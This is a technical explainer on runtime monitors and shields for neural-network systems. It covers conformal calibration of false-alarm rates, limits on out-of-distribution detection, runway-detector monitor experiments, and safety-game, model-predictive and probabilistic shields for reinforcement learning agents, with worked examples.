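*Conformal calibration* turns any score into an alarm with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the procedure. For a target of 1%, it works like this:

1. Set aside 999 normal inputs that played no part in training the network or building the monitor.
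2. Compute the monitor's score for each one.
3. Sort the scores and use the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever a score is above the threshold.

With n calibration scores and a target of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This follows from ranking the score of a new normal input among the 999 others. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions. It causes an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.

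This requires the 1,000 inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration images come from the summer and the new images from the winter.

The proof holds for any score, so even a monitor that assigns random scores has the same guarantee, but it would catch only 1% of the OOD inputs.

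Suppose N's readings are uniform on the unit square and the monitor uses N's output as its score. N's output exceeds 0.9 on 1% of the square, so the threshold will be close to 0.9. N is always correct on the square, so every alarm there is false. At (1.9, 1.9), where N is wrong, its output is 0.8 and the monitor accepts the input. If all the unfamiliar inputs were near that point, the monitor would miss every one, and the guarantee would still hold.

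The limit on false alarms can fail too. If a sensor breaks and the readings cluster around (1, 0), N still gives the correct distance, but the monitor rejects nearly all of its outputs. If the distribution of readings changes so little that no event becomes more than two percentage points more likely than it was during calibration, the false-alarm rate can't rise above 3%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal inputs. If 1% of a car's normal images come from tunnels, a monitor could meet this rate while rejecting every tunnel image. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* addresses this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group that the system can recognise. An engineer who wants to detect the network's errors can calibrate only on inputs that the network gets right, so that the 1% applies to correct outputs.

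### How much the calibration data matter

An engineer normally calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for millions of inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee is weak here, because it averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Some sets give a threshold that is too low, and the monitor then raises too many alarms for as long as it is in use.

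The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a known distribution. With 999 scores and a 1% target, this is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The rate is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above 1.6% for about 5%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this kind of prediction on more than 530,000 images of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, set a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

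Setting the threshold at the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th fixes the problem by giving about 97% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The average false-alarm rate is then 0.5%, but the monitor also catches fewer of the inputs it should catch. Bates and colleagues derive a correction that holds for every threshold at once, which is useful if the engineer wants to adjust the threshold later.

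Unnoticed outliers in the calibration data have the opposite effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why they make the standard method raise too few alarms. If nine of the 999 inputs are outliers with very high scores, the 990th smallest score is the highest normal one, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1%. With ten such outliers, the threshold is an outlier's score. The guarantee on false alarms still holds, but the monitor misses many more of the inputs it was built to catch.

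### Why there is no similar limit on misses

A limit on misses would require some knowledge of the inputs the monitor should reject, which normal data don't provide. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how serious this obstacle is. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-distribution data, gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it, whatever the OOD inputs turn out to be.

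They proved that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, suppose normal readings cover the whole unit square and a broken first sensor always reads between 0.9 and 1. The input (0.95, 0.5) could come from a working sensor or a broken one. The better verdict depends on how often each case produces this input, which we can't learn from working sensors' data.

Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, a finite sample always leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be unfamiliar or may be a normal one that has not come up yet. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable in this case for broad families of detectors, including those that use a neural network of fixed design.

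They also found conditions under which OOD detection is learnable, for example when in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the second condition, but there are more than 10^7,000 possible color images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The result doesn't show that a realistic amount of data would be enough.

Monitors can still work, but a claim such as "detects 90% of OOD inputs" always depends on an assumption about which OOD inputs will occur.

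### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 90% of OOD inputs, and that one input in 10,000 is OOD. Out of a million inputs, 100 are OOD and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are genuine.

This usually doesn't show up in tests, because they contain far more OOD inputs than real operation does. If half the test inputs were OOD, 98.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine.

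For half of the alarms in operation to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. With n calibration inputs, conformal calibration can't guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1) unless the monitor never raises an alarm, so this would take at least 11,000 calibration inputs. The detection rate would probably fall, because a higher threshold lets more OOD inputs through.

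How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If it can switch to a second sensor without any drawback, 99 false alarms for every genuine one may be acceptable. If each alarm stops a car or interrupts a human operator, people will soon ignore the monitor or turn it off.

When there is time to examine a whole batch of inputs, such as a day of recordings, it is possible to limit the share of false alarms directly. Bates and colleagues give each input a *p-value*,

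p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high)/(n + 1)

They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most q, again on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share instead of its expected value.

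But detecting rare events still takes a lot of data. To flag 100 inputs out of a million with q = 10%, the procedure needs 100 p-values of at most 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 calibration scores.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for all three targets on the same task of finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined the ODD mainly by a cone of normal approaches. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and rolled at most 10 degrees to either side.

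The researchers removed the 36% of training images that were outside this cone. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some images outside the ODD.

The monitors work in series:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone, using data from other sensors.
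- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor is a box monitor on the network's last layer, built from correct detections only.

Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all images. *Safety gain* is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. *Residual hazard* is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. *Availability cost* is the share the network gets right and the monitor rejects. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's error rate, which was 20.2% under a strict test of how accurately it located the runway.

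The last column of the table follows from the others. It gives the share of rejected images on which the network was wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
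| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors roughly halve the hazard, but they reject 41% of the images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, not far below the monitors' 9.7%. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three accept.

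Only the model-scope monitor is clearly better than chance at finding errors. The network is wrong about as often as usual on the images that the ODD and OOD monitors reject. Rejecting images outside the ODD can still be right, since nobody has claimed that the system works there, but it did little to remove errors in this test.

The monitors' combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images at random would show nearly the same pattern.

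A second experiment applied five kinds of corruption to the test images: brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise. Each had three levels of severity, giving 15 altered versions of the test set. The aircraft's position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes and was not used. The table shows the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for four of the 15 versions.

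| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD monitor | Model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 8.9%, 15.3%, 31.1% | 5.0%, 19.2%, 7.6% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1%, 1.2%, 66.6% | 8.0%, 21.3%, 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0%, 32.7%, 13.4% | 6.2%, 32.6%, 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6%, 0%, 18.4% | 4.7%, 76.9%, 8.5% |

The OOD monitor rejects every image with strong noise, which removes the hazard. This seems sensible for a camera fault that makes the network wrong four times out of five. But the monitor doesn't detect medium frosted blur, which nearly doubles the network's error rate. It rejects 19% of images with this blur, the same share as without it.

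The model-scope monitor did worst on images with strong noise. The network was wrong on 36% of the images the monitor rejected and 89% of those it accepted, the opposite of what a monitor should achieve. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the network's detections, so it has nothing to check when the network detects no runway.

Dario and colleagues consider the monitored system's availability still too low for safety-critical use. Their results support that conclusion, but they chose simple monitors, and better ones exist for each target.

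### How test results can mislead

In strong fog, the OOD monitor rejected 95% of the images, but the network had found the runway correctly in 70% of those rejected images. An OOD benchmark would count every rejection as a success and give the monitor an excellent score. Safety gain and availability cost separate the rejections where the network was wrong from those where it was right.

Averaging over different kinds of unfamiliar input can hide complete failures. Azeem and colleagues used their tool Monitizer to compare 19 monitors on one small digit classifier. The table shows some of the results on the same scale as before. A score of 0 means the monitor rated every ordinary image as more unusual than every altered or unfamiliar one.

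| Monitor | Random noise | Higher contrast | Inverted colours | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 89 | 20 | 0 | 84 |
| Softmax | 61 | 46 | 56 | 82 |
| ReAct | 56 | 51 | 92 | 84 |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDS), on a GPU | 62 | 64 | 100 | 98 |
| The same, on a CPU | 55 | 46 | 12 | 53 |

GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, was the best of 19 monitors on random noise and tied for the worst on inverted images. Its average over these four tests is 48, and a reader could not infer either result from that number. Azeem and colleagues therefore report each kind of input separately and advise users to decide which kinds matter to them.

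Some of the differences between monitors may come from the software. The results for Energy and MaxLogit, two closely related scores, add up to 99 or 100 in all 12 tests, as they would if one score had its sign reversed. A reversed sign can't explain GradNorm's results, because correcting it would raise the 0 to 100 but lower the 89 to 11.

The last two rows of the table show the same monitor on different hardware. The numbers computed on the two processors differed by at most about one millionth, but a standard function for estimating how the neurons vary together greatly magnified the difference. An engineer should therefore test a monitor on the hardware that will run it. Similarly, a verifier's proof may not hold on a computer with different arithmetic.

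Perhaps the most common mistake is to tune the threshold on the same kind of OOD data used in the test. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this mistake with 24 combinations of monitor, network and dataset, and nine threats such as new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. They chose thresholds using either ordinary images alone or ordinary images plus examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. They always tested on images they had not used for tuning.

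Tuning on only the tested threat gave the best results. Published results that rely on such tuning therefore probably overstate how well a monitor would perform on threats that nobody foresaw. If engineers had examples of the threat, they would normally add them to the network's training data.

Surprisingly, tuning on many other threats didn't help. When the tested threat was unknown, the best choice was to use only ordinary images, including the ones the network gets wrong, and to maximise

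√(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted)

This measure is 0 for a monitor that rejects everything. The more common F1 score doesn't penalise that enough, and in 116 of 864 early experiments it produced a threshold that rejected every test image.

The small size of a test set also adds error to the monitor's measured performance. Novello and colleagues argue that a certification process should replace the performance measured on the test images with a pessimistic estimate, one that is very unlikely to exceed the true value. This corrects for chance in the choice of normal test images, but not for testing on the wrong kind of OOD input.

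Published results can be hard to compare. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), a replication study, attributes this to a lack of clearly defined measures and contributes a framework for testing the methods on common benchmarks. *A Comparison of Monitoring Techniques for Deep Neural Networks* (Bartocci and Essbai, 2024) addresses the same problem. For a particular system, the most informative test is probably to withhold an entire kind of unfamiliar input until the threshold is final, and then measure safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost on that kind alone.

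## Building a shield from a known model of the environment

Unlike a monitor, which checks whether the system should trust a network's output, a *shield* checks whether an agent's chosen action would break a safety rule, and blocks or replaces the action if it would. The shield needs only the state of the environment and the proposed action, not access to the network's internals. One shield can therefore serve every network that controls the same system, and engineers can retrain a network without rebuilding the shield.

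The network N outputs a measurement and takes no actions, so this section illustrates shields with a different example. A car is at distance d from a wall and has speed v. At each step, an agent changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and then d falls by the new v. The speed can't go below 0, and the car crashes if d falls below 0.

At d = 1 and v = 3, the car hasn't crashed yet, but even braking leads to v = 2 and d = −1. A shield that waited until this point would be too late. A car that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 before it stops, so a state is safe exactly when

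d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

These states make up the *safe region*, the states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe from then on. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in the region. The table gives the next d and v for each action.

| Current d, v | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 1, 3: blocked | 2, 2: allowed | 3, 1: allowed |
| 2, 2 | −1, 3: blocked | 0, 2: blocked | 1, 1: allowed |
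| 1, 1 | −1, 2: blocked | 0, 1: allowed | 1, 0: allowed |

At d = 4 and v = 2, the shield blocks acceleration only.

### From hardware to learning agents

Shields began as a safeguard for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use the example of a traffic-light controller for a highway and a farm road. It has to follow three rules:

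- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

The controller may also use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield only has to enforce these three rules. A lookup table is enough for the first two. The third depends on the previous lights, so the shield needs some memory. Bloem and colleagues planted a rare bug that switched green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield inserted one step with both lights red and then let the controller's outputs through again.

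After a correction, this kind of shield can't determine which permitted output the controller should have given, so it tracks several possibilities. This makes it slow to build, and in the worst case the build time grows exponentially with the number of states needed to express the rules. For nine sets of rules about a computer's internal bus, the tool took 0.1 seconds on three and between 8 and 242 seconds on another three. It reached the one-hour time limit on the remaining three.

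*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shielding to agents that learn by trial and error. The traffic-light rules concern only the controller's inputs and outputs, but whether a car crashes depends on how the car responds to each action, so the shield also needs a model of the environment.

### Computing the safe region

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The construction has five steps.

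1. Write the rule in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For the car, the rule is G(d ≥ 0). For the valve, one part of the rule is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which keeps a valve closed for three seconds once it closes.
2. Turn the rule into an *automaton*, a set of states with transitions between them and an error state for violations. The automaton for the valve has to track how long ago the valve last switched.
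3. Build an abstraction of the environment, a model with finitely many states that allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more. The tank gains 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and loses 0 to 1 litres per second at all times.
4. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a *safety game*. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the model allows, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
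5. Solve the game. Start with every state that doesn't break the rule, remove each state in which no action is certain to stay among the remaining states, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining states are the safe region.

For a car at speed 4, the required distance starts at 0. The first three rounds of removal raise it to 3, 5 and 6. It then stays at 6, which matches the formula v(v − 1)/2.

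The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. It also stops the agent from closing the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

The rule must be a *safety* rule, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because no finite delay proves that the car will never arrive.

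### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. At d = 4 and v = 2, the list contains "keep speed" and "brake". A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

Preemptive shields require a learning algorithm that can restrict its choices to a list. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm, and even with a network that has finished training. However, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the corrections can bias what the agent learns. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns a reward. If the training procedure credits the reward to acceleration, the agent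 may keep choosing to accelerate and rely on the shield. If the procedure penalises acceleration, the agent will probably choose it less often, but this is not guaranteed. The shield therefore has to stay after training in both cases.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties for both types of shield:

- *Correctness*: the rule always holds, and the agent always has at least one permitted action.
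- *Minimum interference*: the shield blocks an action only if the model allows a course of events after it that would break the rule whatever the agent did next.

An agent that would follow the rule in every situation the model allows therefore never has an action blocked.

The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the model, though, and a coarse model leads to more interference. In one experiment, a simulated car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by up to 7.5 degrees, so it can turn away from a wall in less than 25 pixels. The shield's input indicated only which sides of the car had a wall closer than 60 pixels, so the shield may well have intervened earlier than necessary.

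Correctness also requires that the system start in the safe region and that the environment do only what the model allows. If the shield observes something that the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is convenient for the proof but dangerous in practice, so a real system should raise an alarm and switch to a fallback.

### Effects on learning

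Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield did not slow learning in any of their four groups of experiments, even though it limits what the agent can try. In most of them, the agent learned faster with the shield.

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without hitting walls. In one world it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps, and in the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
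- **Driving.** The simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, whereas the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations but didn't change how well the agent learned.
- **Water tank.** Agents with and without a shield both found the best way to save energy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

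Building each shield for which the paper gives a time took at most two seconds.

Part of the gain in the grid worlds came from a change to the training procedure, which let an agent that ranked three actions learn about up to four in a single step. In the world with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route. Shielded agents that proposed one action at a time, or received penalties, learned a worse one. The grid-world shields were also built from an exact model of the environment, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

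In a more recent example from Pranger and Könighofer, an agent has to cross a grid without being caught by an opponent. Their shield assumes that the opponent makes the worst possible moves for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and the number of captures kept rising throughout training.

### Rules over real numbers

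Ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with statements that are either true or false, so engineers have to divide quantities such as distance and speed into steps by hand. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) build shields directly from rules that compare numbers. A "theory" here is a system of arithmetic, such as that of the integers or the real numbers.

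The main example has an integer input x and an integer output y. If x is below 10, then y must be above 9 at the next step. If x is at least 10, then y must be at most x at the same step. The method replaces the comparisons "x < 10", "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" with true/false variables and adds a formula that excludes impossible combinations of their values. For example, y can't be both above 9 and at most x when x is 5. The result is an ordinary safety game. During operation, a solver finds a value of y that matches the chosen combination.

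Suppose x is 5 and then 10. At the second step, y must be above 9 and at most 10, so the shield replaces an output of 11 with 10, the only integer allowed.

The shield that is quickest to build selects one combination at each step and replaces any output that doesn't match it. If it selects "y > 9" when x is 15, it will replace an output of 6 even if the rules allow 6. A shield based on the whole safe region avoids these unnecessary corrections but takes longer to compute.

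The solver can also look for the safe value closest to the agent's choice. Suppose the car's speed can change by any amount between −1 and 1. At d = 4 and v = 2, increasing the speed by a gives a speed of 2 + a and a distance of 2 − a. Stopping then takes a distance of (1 + a) + a, which must not exceed 2 − a, so a can be at most 1/3. The shield could reduce full acceleration to 1/3 instead of forbidding acceleration.

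However, an engineer would have to work out this limit and supply it as the rule. Each comparison in the logic uses values from a single moment, so the logic can't express that the next distance equals the current distance minus the speed.

Corrections are fast. Across 13 specifications, computing the replacement number took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for an earlier method.

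For some rules no shield exists, because the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) is about explaining why a shield can't exist in such cases, which could help an engineer decide which part of a rule to relax.

### How the number of states grows

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. This is fast for one car, which has 1,111 states if d goes up to 100 and v up to 10. Adding a second car with its own distance and speed gives about 1.2 million states, and a third gives 1.4 billion.

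Rules about smooth movement also add states. Suppose that, for the passengers' comfort, the car may not switch directly from accelerating to braking. At d = 1 and v = 2, it can still stop in time if it braked or kept its speed in the previous step, but not if it accelerated. The shield therefore has to store the last action, which triples the number of states.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study such rules for systems whose states are positions. Speed depends on the last two positions, acceleration on the last three, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) on the last four. The proposed action supplies the newest position, so the shield can store one fewer position, and they prove that in general it can't store less. On a road with 100 positions, there are up to 100 histories for a speed limit, 10,000 for a limit on acceleration and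 a million for a limit on jerk. Their fastest method therefore discards the histories from which the system can't stay within the speed limit before it considers acceleration.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. They also consider the effort of writing the model in a specialised language one of the main reasons shields are still rare in reinforcement learning. Their software generates the model automatically, but only for a family of grid worlds.

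### Checking an escape route at every step

*Model predictive shielding* checks safety at run time instead of computing the safe region in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives the system a *backup policy*, a simple controller that tries to bring it to a state where it can remain safely, such as a standstill. Before each action the agent proposes, the shield simulates taking that action and then switching to the backup policy. If the simulation reaches such a state within N steps without a violation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

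For the car, the backup policy is to brake until it stops. At d = 4 and v = 2, accelerating leads to d = 1 and v = 3, and braking from there ends in a crash, so the shield rejects the action. Keeping the speed leads to d = 2 and v = 2, and braking from there stops the car at d = 1, so the shield allows it. The shield allows the same actions as the safety game after simulating only a few steps.

Bastani proves by induction that the system stays safe. If the backup policy can rescue the system now, it can still do so after one of its own actions, and the shield allows any other action only after checking that the backup policy could still rescue the system afterward.

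The backup policy doesn't have to be optimal, but a poor one makes the shield more restrictive. If a car can avoid an obstacle only by steering, a shield whose backup policy only brakes will treat the state as unsafe. The simulation also has to run for enough steps. If a car at speed 2 can't stop within the simulated steps, the shield will never let the car go that fast.

The simulation runs at every step and can take up most of the training time, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports for a shield that uses a learned model.

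### Safe but stuck

Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. In the original test, the unshielded network happened to be safe and moved the cart further than the shielded one did, so the safety guarantee reduced the reward somewhat. A shield without a policy for returning the cart to rest was equally safe but hardly let the cart move.

A system can get stuck without breaking a safety rule. The braking car is safe if it stops at the wall and stays there forever, or if it never sets off. Backup policies make this problem worse because their designers usually consider only safety.

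*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can keep an agent from learning its task. In the paper's hardest task, an agent has to pass through openings in two rotating walls to reach a goal. Whenever the agent approached the first opening too aggressively, the ordinary shield pushed it back. In one version of the task, most agents trained with this shield still couldn't get past the first wall by the end of training.

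Their alternative replaces the backup action with a short plan. When the agent's action is unsafe, a planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions from which the backup policy could still rescue the system at every point. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over as before. In that version of the task, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Over eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode, compared with 90 for the ordinary version. (These averages come from the paper's table, while its text gives 24.7 and 124.1.)

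The planner took 0.4 seconds per intervention, which is too slow for many vehicles, although the code was not optimised. It also needs a deterministic environment and a perfect model of it.

Penalties could not replace a shield in these eight tasks. Three methods that only penalized violations during training had negative average returns in every task, because their agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. Most of the agents still broke the safety rule.

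### Shields and unfamiliar inputs

A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. When Bastani ran the cart for 1,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training, the unshielded network was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded one remained safe throughout. The shield had no need to recognise that the situation was new, because the laws of motion hadn't changed. (The proof does not strictly cover this experiment, since the calculations used an approximation of those laws.)

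The guarantee depends on the model and on knowing the current state. Bastani assumes accurate sensors, and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's simulator, while the agent had only the screen image. On a real road, another neural network may estimate the distance d from camera images. If that network outputs 8 when the true distance is 4, the shield will let a car at speed 2 accelerate, which makes a crash unavoidable.

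## Shielding when the model or the sensors are uncertain

The braking car's shield can fail if a sensor misreads the distance. For example, only braking is safe at distance 2 and speed 2, but if the sensor reads a distance of 4, the shield also allows the car to keep a constant speed.

The model can be wrong too, for instance if the brakes sometimes slip. A shield that ruled out every possible crash would then often block everything except standing still, so researchers usually aim to keep the probability of a crash low.

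### Allowing a small risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For example, each attempt to brake might have a 10% chance of failing and leaving the speed unchanged. For each action, a *probabilistic shield* computes the risk of a crash if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.

At distance 4 and speed 2, this risk is 1.1% for braking, 10.9% for keeping the speed and 100% for accelerating. Keeping the speed takes the car to distance 2 and speed 2. If the brakes fail there (10% probability), a crash is unavoidable. If they work, the car reaches distance 1 and speed 1, where it crashes only if the brakes fail twice in a row. The total risk of keeping the speed is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

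An *absolute* threshold blocks every action above a fixed risk. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows only braking at distance 4 and speed 2. At distance 2 and speed 2, even braking has a risk of 10.9%, so the shield leaves the car no allowed action.

A *relative* threshold compares each action with the safest one, for example by allowing up to twice its risk. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer relative thresholds because they always allow at least one action, though even that action may be very dangerous. The rule is also very strict when the safest action carries no risk, because it then allows only actions with zero risk.

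### Why small risks add up

Suppose that at every step an agent can take a shortcut that has a 1% risk of a crash and otherwise returns it to a safe state. A shield with a threshold of 1% allows the shortcut every time. If the agent takes it at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that, with an absolute threshold λ, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, as long as the agent starts in a safe state, always knows its true state and never gets stuck. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over 100 steps, the threshold would have to be about 0.01%, which could block many reasonable actions. This bound doesn't cover relative thresholds.

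It would be better to limit the total risk directly, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee both safety and maximal permissiveness in every MDP when the permitted risk is strictly between 0 and 1 (Theorem 3). A maximally permissive shield does not interfere with any safe agent. A shield for a rule that must never fail can be both safe and maximally permissive.

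The proof uses a small example. A system goes to place A or place B with equal probability. In each place it can act safely or take an action that certainly ends in disaster, and the permitted total risk is 50%. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two places is within the limit, but one that takes it in both has a risk of 100%. When the system is in A and the agent proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in B. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an agent that is within the limit. If it allows the action in A and, for the same reason, in B, the total risk can reach 100%.

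Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else, so it never interferes with a safe agent but can let the total risk exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken, which keeps the total risk within the limit. In the experiments, however, it allowed little more than a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

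A *saturated* shield is safe but can't allow any further agent without becoming unsafe. It commits to a choice, such as allowing the dangerous action in A but never in B. The researchers have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one gradually. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it blocked and permits those that keep the worst-case total risk within the limit. It waits until the episode ends because the researchers proved that updating the shield at every step can let unsafe agents through.

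The table shows their results for a reward-seeking agent that manages a device's power supply. Without a shield, the agent had a 47.9% probability of breaking the safety rule. Each cell gives that probability with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Permitted total risk | No avoidable risk | Step-by-step threshold | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|
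| 1% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.0% |
| 5% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 83.9% |
| 20% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87.0% |

The step-by-step threshold never intervened, although the agent's risk was far above every limit. The online shield kept to the limits but gave the agent only modest extra freedom here. It helped more in a drone delivery task with a 20% risk limit, where it allowed 53.8% of a similar agent's choices, compared with 20.7% for the strictest shield.

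### Estimating the probabilities from data

These shields need the exact transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. Suppose the brakes fail in 10 of 100 tests. The estimate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If the true rate is 17.6%, keeping the speed unchanged at distance 4 and speed 2 has a risk of about 20%, not the 10.9% computed from the estimate. A shield that relies on the estimate and has a threshold of 15% would wrongly allow this action.

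*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from the whole interval. It uses a *robust MDP*, which has a set of possible probabilities for each action instead of a single value, and requires the rule to hold for the worst values in the set. With 1,000 failures in 10,000 tests, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 10.6% and the worst-case risk to 11.6%, so the same shield would allow the car to keep its speed.

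Their shield also limits the total risk with a budget, which starts at the permitted total, for example 5%. At every step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive a budget below its lowest achievable risk.

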